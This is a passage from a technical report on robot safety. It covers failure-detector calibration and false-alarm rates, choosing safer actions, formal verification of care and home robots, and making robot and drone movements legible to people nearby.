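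The two targets may also conflict. If keeping false alarms below 5% requires a threshold of at least 0.7, and catching 90% of failures requires a threshold of at most 0.5, no threshold does both. Podolinsky and colleagues use a related method that looks for a threshold meeting both targets with 90% confidence. It found none in 4 to 7 of 14 test set-ups, depending on the target. A method that limits only false alarms would still have returned a threshold in those set-ups, so this result is useful to know before release.

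### Why a new site breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument works only if the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. A second bar with dimmer light and taller glasses breaks this assumption. Successful runs there may all score higher than before, and if 30% of them exceed the old threshold, the false-alarm rate is 30%, regardless of the rate calculated earlier. If scores fall instead, the detector will miss more failures. An update to the policy can also shift the scores, because it changes the internal activity that many detectors use.

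In tests for *SAFE*, the false-alarm rate on new tasks exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. The detector by Podolinsky and colleagues met both targets on familiar tasks whenever the method found a threshold. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in only 40–86% of cases, depending on how strict the target was. The older methods tested for comparison met it in at most 21% of cases.

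*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) prepares the detector for such changes by also training and calibrating it on runs with extra objects, different backgrounds and reworded instructions. This improved detection in simulation and on a real arm. But for one of the two policies on the real arm, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.54, while an alarm that always sounded would have scored 0.73. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

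The restaurant would do better to record 100 new successful runs at the second bar. At a minute each, that takes less than two hours, but the runs should include quiet afternoons and busy evenings.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose the arm places 200 glasses a day and fails once in 1,000 attempts. Its detector catches 98% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, roughly the rates that Sun and colleagues report for single movements. The share of alarms that are genuine is

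$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.98}{0.001 \times 0.98 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.019.$$

Only one alarm in 52 is genuine. The staff get about ten false alarms a day and a genuine one roughly every five days, so after the first week a busy waiter will probably assume that the next alarm is false.

In a laboratory test with equal numbers of failed and successful runs, like the one by Bhardwaj and colleagues, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be genuine. As the policy improves, each alarm is less likely to be genuine, because there are fewer failures to detect while false alarms continue.

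A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but the number of calibration runs limits how low a rate the developer can guarantee. With 100 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that conformal prediction can guarantee is 1/101, or about 1%. Even if the detector still caught 98% of failures at that threshold, which is unlikely, only 9% of its alarms would be genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, and guaranteeing that takes at least 999 successful calibration runs.

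It may be easier to make false alarms less disruptive. If the arm pauses for two seconds and looks again, ten false alarms a day add up to only 20 seconds of delay, and nobody has to walk over. The restaurant can have the arm call a waiter only if the alarm persists after the pause.

### Recognising danger and choosing a safer action

Ideally, the robot would respond to an alarm by choosing a better movement. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested in simulation whether a world model can make that choice. A run counted as unsafe if the robot moved an object it should have left alone by more than 5 millimetres, pressed with more than 200 newtons, hit itself or tilted a carried object too far. In one set of ten household tasks, the robot control model π0.5 completed 88% of its runs, but 26% of all runs were both successful and unsafe. Even a perfect detector of task failure would not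 flag those runs.

Bolla first used the simulator itself as a perfect world model. Before each movement, the software copied the state of the simulation and tried out the policy's plan for the next half second. If the plan broke a safety rule, the software tried 15 alternatives from the same policy and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all of them were unsafe, it also considered lifting the arm slightly. The share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. For π0.5 in the ten household tasks, it rose from 70.5% to 94%, while the success rate fell from 88% to 83%.

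A real robot can't copy the state of a restaurant, so Bolla replaced the simulator with learned models. Six networks, called critics, learned to estimate the risk of a violation from 46,202 decisions, each with 16 possible plans. All six recognised dangerous situations fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.86. But one critic received only the situation, without the plan, and none of the others beat it. When the other five ranked the 16 plans within one situation, their AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

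The critics had learned to estimate how dangerous a situation was, which is different from identifying which movement would make it safer. If a glass stands close to the arm's elbow, every plan looks risky, and a few millimetres determine which one knocks it over. When Bolla gave the simulator object positions with a typical error of 2.35 millimetres, it still distinguished unsafe plans from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.95. But where a safe alternative existed, it picked one only 61% of the time instead of always, compared with 28% by chance.

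The training data probably contributed too, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions included both safe and unsafe plans. More decisions of this kind might produce better critics. Video prediction didn't solve the problem either. One video model predicted the positions of disturbed objects with a typical error of 6.5 millimetres, which was worse than the 5.8 millimetres obtained by assuming that nothing moved.

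The results of Sun and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. Their software rejects a doubtful plan and requests another, up to five in all. This raised the average success rate over four sets of simulated tasks from 30.8% to 37.6%. Picking one of five plans at random brought no consistent improvement, so the detector's scores did help. But the researchers measured completed tasks, not safety violations, and they didn't test how well the detector ranks plans within one situation. An assessor should ask for that test whenever a developer says that a robot will "choose a safer action".

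### Stop, retry, ask or hand over

Stopping is the best first response if the robot has a safe state. The bar arm can hold still with a glass in its gripper. Stopping gives the robot or a person time to solve the problem that caused the alarm.

Retrying helps when the failure was bad luck, such as a glass slipping on a wet bar, but much less when the situation is the problem. Bolla examined 106 decisions at which all 16 plans were unsafe. Drawing new plans produced a safe one in 6% of cases. Pausing first helped in 42% to 66%, depending on how the arm paused, and moving the arm first helped in 76%. A robot should therefore change something before retrying and stop after two or three attempts. If it has dropped a glass, it shouldn't retry until somebody has cleared away the pieces.

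A simple fixed response may provide most of the safety gain. When Bolla let the software choose only between the original plan and the small lifts, the share of safe runs for π0.5 came within 0.8 percentage points of the full method in one set of tasks and 3.5 in another. However, the software relied on the perfect simulator to decide when a lift was better. It also took 5 to 8 seconds to work out a response to an unsafe plan, but the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second.

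Asking a person works when a short answer can solve the problem, such as which of two glasses the guest ordered. The robot stays in control and only has to wait. In a handover, someone takes over the movement itself, which requires a trained operator, a working connection and enough warning. In the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the progress probe's alarms came on average 60% of the way through a failed run. In a 20-second run, that leaves eight seconds at most. A waiter at the other end of the room may need 15, so the arm has to stop by itself before it calls anyone.

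Knowing the type of failure can help in choosing between these responses. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector also predicts what is going wrong, such as a bad grip or a lack of progress, and they suggest preparing for the most dangerous of the three failures it rates most likely. In one demonstration, the detector warned that a gripper was about to miss a mushroom. The software paused the policy, moved the gripper's camera towards the mushroom and resumed the policy, and the robot picked the mushroom up. The researchers present this as an illustration and didn't measure how often such corrections work.

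Intervening also prevents people from seeing what would have happened otherwise. If a waiter stops the arm and the glass stays whole, nobody knows whether the alarm was genuine, so the restaurant can't calculate its false-alarm rate from the daily log. It could measure that rate after closing time by using plastic cups and letting the arm continue after each alarm.

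## What formal verification proves about a robot

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a robotic system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the model covers. It can therefore rule out a failure in the model, whereas a robot that has passed 3,000 trials may still fail the next one, and a failure detector may miss it. The real robot may still fail if it or its surroundings differ from the model.

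### Checking every state of a care robot

Suppose a care robot has an arm that serves drinks to a patient at a table. While anyone is within one metre, the arm must never move faster than 0.25 metres a second. The developer has written two rules:

- **Person rule:** if a person is within one metre, move slowly.
- **Cup rule:** if a cup is tipping over, move fast to catch it.

The arm moves slowly at all other times. If both rules apply, the cup rule has priority, because the developer was thinking of hot tea.

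To model-check these rules, an engineer describes the robot as a set of states. Each state records whether a person is near, whether a cup is tipping and whether the arm is moving fast, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. The engineer also defines the transitions, which are the possible steps from one state to another. People may come and go and cups may tip at any step, while the rules determine the arm's speed.

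The engineer then writes the requirement in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{near} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{fast}).$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", the arrow means "implies" and $\neg$ means "not". Two other common symbols are $\mathbf{F}$, "at some point in the future", and $\mathbf{X}$, "at the next step".

A model checker is a program that starts in the initial state, follows every transition and records each state it reaches until it finds no new ones. If none of these states breaks the requirement, the requirement holds in every run of the model, however long. Otherwise the program outputs the steps that led to the bad state, which engineers call a counterexample. For the care robot, it might be:

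1. Nobody is near, the cup is upright and the arm is moving slowly.
2. A person comes within one metre, and the arm keeps moving slowly.
3. The cup tips, and the arm speeds up right beside the person.

A tester who tried each rule separately would have passed both. Giving priority to the rule about the person removes the conflict, but the robot will spill some tea.

In a more realistic model, the arm might need one step, a tenth of a second, to slow down. If it is catching a cup when somebody comes within a metre, it will then still be moving fast for one step, whichever rule has priority. The developer could relax the requirement to $\mathbf{G}(\text{near} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\,\text{fast})$, which allows the arm that step, or make the arm start slowing down earlier. At 1.6 metres a second, a person covers 16 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the arm would have to react when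 the person is 1.16 metres away.

### The rules of a home assistant

Larger sets of rules contain similar conflicts. Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, checked the rules of a Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with one arm that acts as a butler in a test house near Hatfield, England. It has 31 behaviours, such as answering the door, each with a priority. Some of them stop if a more urgent one comes up. The model had 130,593 reachable states, and a desktop PC checked each of these properties in 8 to 12 seconds:

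| Property | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and nobody knows, the robot will eventually go to the living room and say so | False | The doorbell has priority over the fridge |
| The same, once the robot has selected the fridge alert | True | No other behaviour can interrupt the alert |
| If someone sends the robot to the kitchen, it will eventually get there | False | More urgent behaviours can delay or interrupt the trip |

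When a property comes out false, the engineer has to decide whether the counterexample reveals a mistake in the rules, the model or the property. For example, the model lets every sensor change at any time, so someone might close the fridge while the robot is answering the door, and then nobody needs an alert. A conflict over the five o'clock medicine reminder would be more serious. The reminder has a lower priority than both the doorbell and the fridge alert, and either can interrupt it.

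The team had proved some properties in an earlier model but could not prove any of them in the new one. In the earlier model, the doorbell never rang, only the person's choices could vary, and behaviours had no priorities, so those proofs applied to a simpler setting than the house in Hatfield.

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, tried to model the person more realistically. They used a log of people's activities in the house, first in the recorded order, then in any order, and finally with activities allowed to overlap, as when someone eats in front of the television. They checked the same four properties each time. The recorded order covers only one possible day, while allowing any order covers many more, including some that no real person would have.

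A proof about a robot's rules also no longer applies once those rules change. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that a home assistant may learn new behaviours after it is deployed. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of specialists, says that residents of the test house can create new behaviours themselves and that the researchers provided a way to verify them. If a check takes only seconds, the robot can wait to use a new rule until the whole set has passed. This works for rules stored in a database, but not for a retrained neural network, which has no list of rules to recheck.

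### Comparing proof, simulation and experiment

A calculation can be correct for its model and still be a poor forecast of what the robot will do. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) examines BERT 2, a humanoid torso that hands a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers analysed this task with a simulator, with volunteers and with a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a property is to hold.

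The model checker calculated a success rate of almost 100%. In the simulator, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, because the robot sometimes dropped the leg, which the formal model didn't allow for. Before recruiting volunteers, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, and it dropped it three times. Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. Ten of the failures occurred because the sensors failed to detect that the person was ready, and two because of the grip.

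Adding the measured sensor errors to the formal model hardly changed its result, because the modelled robot kept rereading its sensors for up to 100 seconds and nearly always got a correct reading eventually. But the measured errors were rates per handover, so the researchers had to limit each sensor in the model to one decision. This reduced the calculated success rate to 90%. Adding grip failures and a rare software crash reduced it to 88%.

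The researchers also adjusted the simulator, which then gave 87.8%. This close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had tuned both models to the experiment. The formal result is simply the product of four rates:

$$0.998 \times 0.98 \times 0.929 \times 0.969 \approx 0.88.$$

These are the chances that the software doesn't crash, the grip holds, and the pressure and location sensors work. All except the software figure come from the 100 handovers with volunteers. If those were independent trials, the true success rate could plausibly be between 80% and 93%.

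The disagreements were more useful than the final match, because each method revealed something that another had missed:

| Method | What it added | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Checked every possible sequence of events in the model | Speeds and distances, which it didn't include |
| Simulation | Revealed grip failures and one software crash in 500 runs | The speed limit within 10 centimetres of a person, because nobody came that close |
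| Experiment | Measured how often the grip and sensors really fail | The crash, and what happens when a person isn't ready |

The robot was also supposed to start each handover at restricted speed. It broke this rule in 20 of the 98 real tests that could be judged and in 63 of 500 simulated tests. The formal model did not include speed, so it could not be used to check the rule. Webster and colleagues recommend adding a speed limit for when the robot resets.

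In the formal model, the robot never let go of the table leg before the person was ready. No experiment tested this, because every volunteer was ready every time. The modelled person was always attentive, and the modelled sensors never wrongly indicated readiness, because that error hadn't occurred in the tests with volunteers. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen with a patient who looks away and lets go. To find out, a developer could ask volunteers to get distracted on purpose, with a soft object in place of the table leg.

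### Bounding the output of a neural network

A neural network has no written rules, so a verifier has to show that its output stays within a limit for every input in some region. Suppose a tiny network sets the care robot's arm speed $v$, in metres a second, from the distance $d$ to the nearest person, in metres:

$$a = \max(0,\, d-0.2), \qquad b = \max(0,\, d-0.6), \qquad v = 0.5a - 0.5b.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the network's two units. Each outputs zero unless its input is positive, as units in many real networks do. The verifier has to prove that $v$ is at most 0.25 whenever $d$ is between 0 and 1.

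A quick method bounds each unit separately. The highest possible value of $a$ is 0.8 and the lowest possible value of $b$ is 0, so $v$ cannot exceed 0.4. This is above the limit, so it proves nothing. The bound is too high because $a$ reaches 0.8 only when the person is a metre away, and at that distance $b$ isn't zero. An exact method considers separately which units are switched on:

| Distance | Units switched on | Speed |
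|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 m | None | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 m | $a$ | Rises from 0 to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.6 to 1 m | $a$ and $b$ | 0.2 m/s |

The arm never exceeds 0.2 metres a second, which proves the property. But every additional unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to check one by one.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues made exact verification practical for networks with hundreds of units, using a program called Reluplex. It splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only when it has to, which avoids most of the splits. They used it on networks for a drone collision-avoidance system, each with 300 units. Newer programs such as α,β-CROWN calculate bounds quickly and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

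Verifiers can handle much larger image networks when the input region is small, for example when it contains only tiny changes to one photograph. A proof for that region might show that faint noise doesn't make a network miss a particular pedestrian, but it wouldn't cover other pedestrians. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) reports that whole robot policies the size of modern vision-language-action models are still far too large for any existing verifier.

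A limit on the network's output isn't enough to prevent a collision. The arm's speed changes its distance from the person, which changes the network's next input. To prove anything about the whole movement, engineers have to examine the network together with a model of the arm and the person, for example with reachability analysis.

### Verifying a small network behind a large one

Corsi and colleagues give a small network the final decision so that they don't have to verify the large one. In their design, called FEARL, a large network processes the camera image and the instruction, and summarises them in 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. The small network uses this summary and readings from a safety sensor to choose the movement. It has two layers of 32 units. In the indoor version, it has about 2,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 256 million in one of the large networks they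 used.

For an indoor robot, the safety sensor is a lidar that measures distance in 11 directions. One of the robot's five safety properties is that it must not drive forward if the three middle readings are at most 20 centimetres. The small network has to satisfy this property for every possible summary from the large one. The result therefore holds even if the large network processes the instruction incorrectly or detects an open door where there is none.

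The verifier divides the possible inputs into regions and looks for those where the small network is safe. In simulation, it certified 78.9% of the inputs for one indoor version and 91.2% for another. A safety filter covers the rest, and with it the robots broke none of the stated properties in simulated tests. But the success rate of the version based on a vision-language-action model dropped from 80.1% to 68.2%.

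The certificate is weaker than an ordinary proof. The verifier uses random samples, with a target of 99.99% confidence that the small network is unsafe for at most 0.5% of the certified inputs. This percentage counts all sensor readings equally, but a real robot encounters some far more often than others. In an extreme case that the guarantee doesn't exclude, a robot would encounter only 1% of the possible inputs, including all the undetected unsafe ones, and could be in an unsafe situation up to 39% of the time.

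The researchers also tested a version of the indoor robot in a real room. With the filter, it reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs and never collided with anything. Without the filter, it collided in 5 of 18 runs. The filter helped, but with only 18 runs, the filtered robot's true collision rate could still be up to 15%.

The result also depends on the lidar detecting the obstacle. If one of the 11 directions has no valid reading, the software enters the maximum distance, 3 metres. Glass often returns no usable signal, so the robot could drive into a glass door without violating any of its properties. Entering zero instead would make the robot stop, but it might also stop in open spaces where nothing reflects the laser. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover requirements that depend on what an object is, such as not putting a drinking glass near the edge of a table.

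### Checking the actual run

Run-time verification checks a property while the robot is working. A program called a monitor reads events such as "person within one metre" and "arm moving fast", and reports when they break the property. It follows only the current run, so it doesn't have to search billions of states. Unlike a safety filter, a monitor doesn't change the robot's commands unless a developer connects it to something that does.

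The developer may need to reword the property. No finite record can disprove "the robot will eventually report the open fridge", because the robot might still report it after the record ends. Adding a deadline, such as two minutes, makes the property possible to disprove.

An ordinary monitor reports a violation only once it has happened. Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, describe one that also looks ahead, using a model of what the robot may do next. Their example is a rover that measures radiation at five points in a simulated nuclear waste store. If a reading is orange or red, it must return to the entrance and abort its mission. After each event, the monitor reaches one of four verdicts:

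| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| The property will certainly hold | After a red reading, the rover will abort |
| The property will certainly fail | After a red reading, the rover can no longer complete its mission |
| Undecided | After a green reading, the rover may still visit all five points |
| The robot has departed from the model | After a red reading, the rover drives to another measuring point |

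A care robot could use such a monitor to alert a nurse as soon as it can no longer deliver a patient's medicine, before the patient misses a dose. But the predictions are valid only while the robot behaves as the model allows, so the monitor cannot predict a flat tyre if the model doesn't include that possibility.

### How often proofs reach working robots

Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 on mobile robots and autonomous vehicles. Of these, 130 used model checking, 24 used run-time verification, and 18 used theorem proving, in which a person or program derives a property by logical steps instead of searching states. Only 31 papers applied formal methods to a robot with a learned component, though the number has grown since 2018.

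These figures count publications, so they don't show how many robots in service have verified software. The 11 case studies in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* are mostly research prototypes and competition tasks. According to the same source, some known techniques could already solve practical problems but are not regularly used. When a manufacturer describes a robot as "formally verified", an assessor should therefore ask which component the proof covers, what property it establishes and what it assumes.

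### What a proof leaves open

Any model leaves something out. The care robot's developer may have measured how quickly an empty arm slows down, while an arm holding a full jug takes twice as long. The proof then still holds for the model, but the real arm breaks the limit. The developer can check in service that the arm slows as quickly as the model assumes, as with the museum drone's brakes. The developer should also try to disprove the model with experiments before relying on it, as Webster and colleagues did with their gripper.

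Perception is harder to verify because nobody can write an exact definition of "there is a person" in terms of pixels. The model treats "near" as either true or false, but a camera in the ward may fail to recognise a patient under a blanket, and the arm will then move fast beside them while obeying every verified rule. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* calls for new languages to specify perception, including ones that allow for it being right only with some probability. A simpler remedy is to replace "person" with "anything within one metre", which a distance sensor can detect directly. The arm would also slow down for chairs, which may be acceptable at a bedside but not in a crowded restaurant.

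The number of states can also grow too large to search. The Hatfield house has more than 50 sensors. If each had only two values, there would be over $10^{15}$ combinations, before counting anything the robot does. Dixon's team kept their model small by leaving out details, for example by counting an hour in 15-minute steps. Engineers can also verify each component separately. They might test whether the camera software reports everyone within 1.2 metres in a tenth of a second, and then prove that the arm's rules are safe if it does. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* recommends this approach but says that how to combine the results of different methods is still an open question. If the camera software meets its target only 99.9% of the time, the proof about the rules doesn't apply to the remaining 0.1%.

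A model also needs assumptions about people. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) models a person as moving at random on a grid representing the floor of a house. A real child may walk straight at the robot, which a random walker would seldom do. For safety properties, it is better to let the modelled person do anything physically possible. As with the museum drone, the developer can then promise only what the robot itself will do, not that nobody will run into it. Probabilities are more useful for questions about performance, such as how often the robot arrives late.

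Good manners may be the hardest requirement to formalise. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives the example "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate". No current method can check that requirement as written, but developers can formalise parts of it. *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Silano, Afifi and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for a drone that hands tools to a worker on a power line. The planner's requirements for safety, comfort and timing are written in signal temporal logic, which can express distances and deadlines. One requirement is that the drone must not approach the worker from behind. The team has tested the planner only in simulation.

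The museum could write a similar rule for its drone:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,600]}\,(\text{behind} \rightarrow d \ge 2).$$

During a ten-minute tour, the drone would have to stay at least 2 metres from anyone whose back is turned to it, except the visitor it is guiding. The rule might have protected the woman in Macau who noticed a robot behind her, but proving that the drone follows the rule can't settle disagreements about whether 2 metres is enough.

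A robot can also follow every such rule and still be rude. A restaurant's robot host may stop one metre from each guest, as required, and block the only way to the toilets. The developer can add a rule against waiting in narrow passages, but somebody will have to watch guests get past the robot to find the next such problem.

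## Making the robot's next move clear to people nearby

A guest who meets the restaurant's robot host in a narrow aisle has a second or two to step left, step right or wait. The guest can judge the robot's next move only from how it looks and moves. A guest who guesses wrong may drop a tray even if the robot follows all its rules.

### Predictable and legible movement

Someone who knows a robot's goal expects it to take a certain path. Someone who doesn't know the goal tries to infer it from the path so far. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that a movement can suit one of these observers and not the other. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call a movement predictable if it matches what an observer expects, given the goal. They call it legible if it lets an observer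 infer the goal quickly and confidently. In symbols, the two inferences run in opposite directions:

$$\text{predictability: } G \mapsto \xi_{S\to G}, \qquad \text{legibility: } \xi_{S\to Q} \mapsto G.$$

Here $G$ is the goal, $S$ is the starting point, $Q$ is the robot's current position and $\xi$ is the path between the points named.

If observers expect the robot to be efficient, the most predictable path is the shortest one. To infer the goal, they compare how much of a detour the path so far would be for each possible goal. If all goals seem equally likely at first, the probability of each is

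$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\text{detour}_G}{\lambda}\right).$$

The detour is the distance covered so far, plus the shortest remaining route to $G$, minus the shortest route from $S$ to $G$. The number $\lambda$ comes from a similar formula in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) and is larger for distracted observers.

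Suppose two tables stand five metres into the restaurant, one of them a metre to the left of the door and the other a metre to the right. The host is walking to the right-hand table. Once it is one metre into the room, guests would give that table these probabilities:

| Host's path | Extra distance | Attentive guest ($\lambda$ = 20 cm) | Distracted guest ($\lambda$ = 1 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the table | None | 62% | 52% |
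| 80 cm to the right first, then to the table | 19 cm | 87% | 59% |

The straight path is more predictable and the detour is more legible. The detour helps a distracted guest much less.

Dragan and Srinivasa compared legible and direct movements in an experiment with 432 people recruited online. In one part, viewers watched a video of a dot, a two-armed robot or a person moving towards one of two neighbouring targets, and stopped it when they thought they knew which target it was. On a score that combined speed and correctness, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the direct ones 5.73. Random guessing would have scored 2.5.

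Exaggerating the path helps only up to a point. In a second experiment, with 320 participants, viewers' scores stopped improving beyond a moderate detour. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the first half of a very exaggerated path were less confident, and more of them believed the dot was heading for neither target. Similarly, if a robot host walks along the far wall to signal "right-hand table", people might think it is going to neither table.

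### What people expect from a robot's body

For the two-armed robot, viewers did not find the direct path more predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five other people how they expected it to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was so big it would knock over the other object. Another thought the robot wasn't flexible enough to reach straight ahead as a person would. So a developer can't assume that people expect the direct path, especially when they can only guess what the robot is able to do.

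A human-like shape may make those guesses worse. When the robot host turns its head towards a guest, the guest may think it has noticed them, but the camera that detects people could be in its chest and could have missed them. Guests may also expect a robot with arms to catch a falling glass, or to steady itself if somebody bumps into it.

A description can raise false expectations too. In *Co-existing with Drones*, Bretin, Cross and Khamis (2024) had 45 people walk past a hovering drone in virtual reality. Some had first read a text that compared it to a pet and called it "Happy". They expected a warmer character than the people who had read a technical description, and several were surprised to find a large black machine. But the text made no significant difference to how close people came to the drone.

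People can sometimes foresee a robot's error if they can see what will cause it. The customer near Detroit could see both Amazon's drone and the cable above it, so he knew what was about to happen. A guest can't see that the robot host has mistaken a mirror for an open aisle, and clearly signalling a turn towards the mirror would only make the mistake look like a sound decision. If its failure detector raises an alarm, the host should stop and say that it can't find the way, so that guests know not to rely on its next move.

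### Passing someone in a hallway

In a hallway, people need to know which side a robot will pass on, but seldom where it is going. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people from a university walk up and down a mock hallway two metres wide while a wheeled robot came towards them at 0.33 metres a second. The robot used five control methods in turn. For each encounter, the researchers calculated how early the person and robot were on course to pass with their centres at least 80 centimetres apart, and how much of the avoidance the robot did.

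| What the robot's movement signalled | Time before the closest point | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| The passing side that was already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% |
| A side chosen at random beforehand | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% |

The robot signalled that it was heading for the end of the hallway by driving straight down the middle. This path was predictable and legible, but it didn't show people which way to step.

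These times partly reflect the robot's own behaviour. A robot that moves aside early creates a gap even if the person hasn't understood what it is about to do. But people also changed speed less abruptly with all three passing-side methods than with the other two. They rated the two methods that adapted to them as the most competent. Both respond to the person's likely path, as do safety filters that model human intent.

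Participants gave similar answers for all five methods when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading. A developer who asked only that question would have missed the difference in how people moved. Another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They also rated the methods alike, but they and the robot were on course to pass each other safely 2.35 seconds in advance with the best method, compared with 0.81 seconds when the robot gave no signal.

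The restaurant would have to repeat this test with its own host, which walks more than twice as fast, and in its own aisle, which is half a metre narrower. If a waiter approaches at 1.1 metres a second and the host at 0.8, the host has to move aside when they are about three metres apart to give the waiter 1.6 seconds of warning.

### How a delivery drone should approach

People find it hard to judge where a drone above them will come down. In *Behavioral Effects of a Delivery Drone on Feelings of Uncertainty*, Lingam, Petermeijer and colleagues put 45 people in a virtual park, where a drone carrying a defibrillator arrived at a height of 45 metres. In half the trials, it flew level until it was 7 metres from the participant and then came straight down. In the others, it descended to the same point along a quarter circle. It hovered 7 metres above the ground, then either landed with the package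 or lowered it on a cable. Participants experienced each combination three times and continuously reported their uncertainty with a slider.

Participants were less uncertain when the drone approached on a curve and when it used the cable. Afterwards, 41 of the 45 preferred the curve. Between the cable and the landing, 25 preferred the cable and 14 the landing. When they sketched the straight descent, 30 drew the drone closer than it had been, compared with five for the curve. At the start of the straight descent, the drone was 81 degrees above the horizontal, so it looked almost directly overhead. The experiment's dimensions imply that this angle never exceeded about 65 degrees on the curved path.

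A curved approach also need not increase the danger from overhead cables. Below 10 metres, the path in this experiment stays within about 12 centimetres of a vertical line, so a drone could follow it down between cables and climb back up through the same narrow column of air.

When the drone hovered, most participants were unsure what it would do next, especially after the delivery, and one wondered if it was about to attack. A drone that has finished its task should leave promptly. If it needs a moment to check the air above it first, it should signal why it is waiting.

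Lingam and colleagues told participants what the drone was bringing and where it would come from, neither of which a passer-by would know. The virtual park also had no propeller wind and no risk of injury, so a real landing might disturb people much more.

A drone's flight path can also serve as a signal. Lingam and colleagues describe a video study in which Bevins and Duncan tested 20 flight paths. Viewers took a straight descent to mean that the drone was landing, and a U-shaped path, which curves and ends with a climb, to mean that they should keep away. A designer should therefore show people the whole manoeuvre and ask what they would do, instead of inventing a code that passers-by have to learn.

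### Lights, arrows and circles on the ground

Explicit signals can reduce bystanders' uncertainty much more than the choice between landing and lowering the package by cable. In *Unpacking the message* (Lingam, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2026), 150 people in the United States watched videos of drone deliveries and imagined themselves as bystanders. The drone gave no signal, showed an up or down arrow on a display, blinked an upper or lower light, or projected an "H" inside a circle onto the ground. The researchers didn't explain the signals to participants.

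Viewers' uncertainty averaged about 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 without a signal. The published averages imply that it was about 2.4 with one. Viewers liked the projection best, followed by the arrow. The lights did worst, partly because viewers struggled to tell which light was blinking on a drone above them.

The projection marks the landing spot and the area to avoid, and people can see it without looking up. But viewers said it might be hard to see in bright daylight or on uneven ground, and that only people in front of the drone could see its lights. Some suggested putting lights all round the drone to attract attention and projecting where the package will land. This combination would suit the museum's indoor galleries, although the museum's drone would still need sound for the visitor it is guiding.

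### How close is too close

For *Mapping Safe Zones for Co-located Human-UAV Interaction*, Abioye, Bidgood and colleagues (2024) asked 18 students to press a button whenever a drone 45 centimetres across made them uncomfortable, and used the results from 14. With one drone, 64% of the presses from one seat and 55% from another came when it was one to two metres away. With two drones, most presses came at two to three metres away. They therefore recommend a distance of at least two metres with one drone and three metres with several.

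The evidence for the extra metre comes from only five students, who saw two drones. All participants wore goggles and sat behind a net, and the drone never came closer than one metre. Pilots flew it by hand, which may have made it look unsteady.

Earlier studies that Abioye and colleagues summarise suggest shorter distances. In one, people stopped a small drone at an average distance of 65 centimetres. In another, discomfort grew once a tiny drone came within 1.2 metres. Two metres is therefore a cautious starting point for a drone of this size rather than a fixed limit of human tolerance.

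The students pressed the button about twice as often when they had their backs to the drone, 55 times compared with 27 over the two seats. However, the drone flew part of that route more than twice as fast, so speed may have contributed. The result still supports approaching from the front, as does the case of the woman in Macau who was startled by a robot behind her.

Studies disagree on how a drone's height affects the distance people keep from it. In the study by Bretin and colleagues, people kept an average of 93 centimetres from a drone above eye level, 105 from one at eye level and 115 from one below eye level. In an earlier experiment that Lingam and colleagues cite, people kept further from a drone with a face when it was at 1.8 metres than when it was at 1.2.

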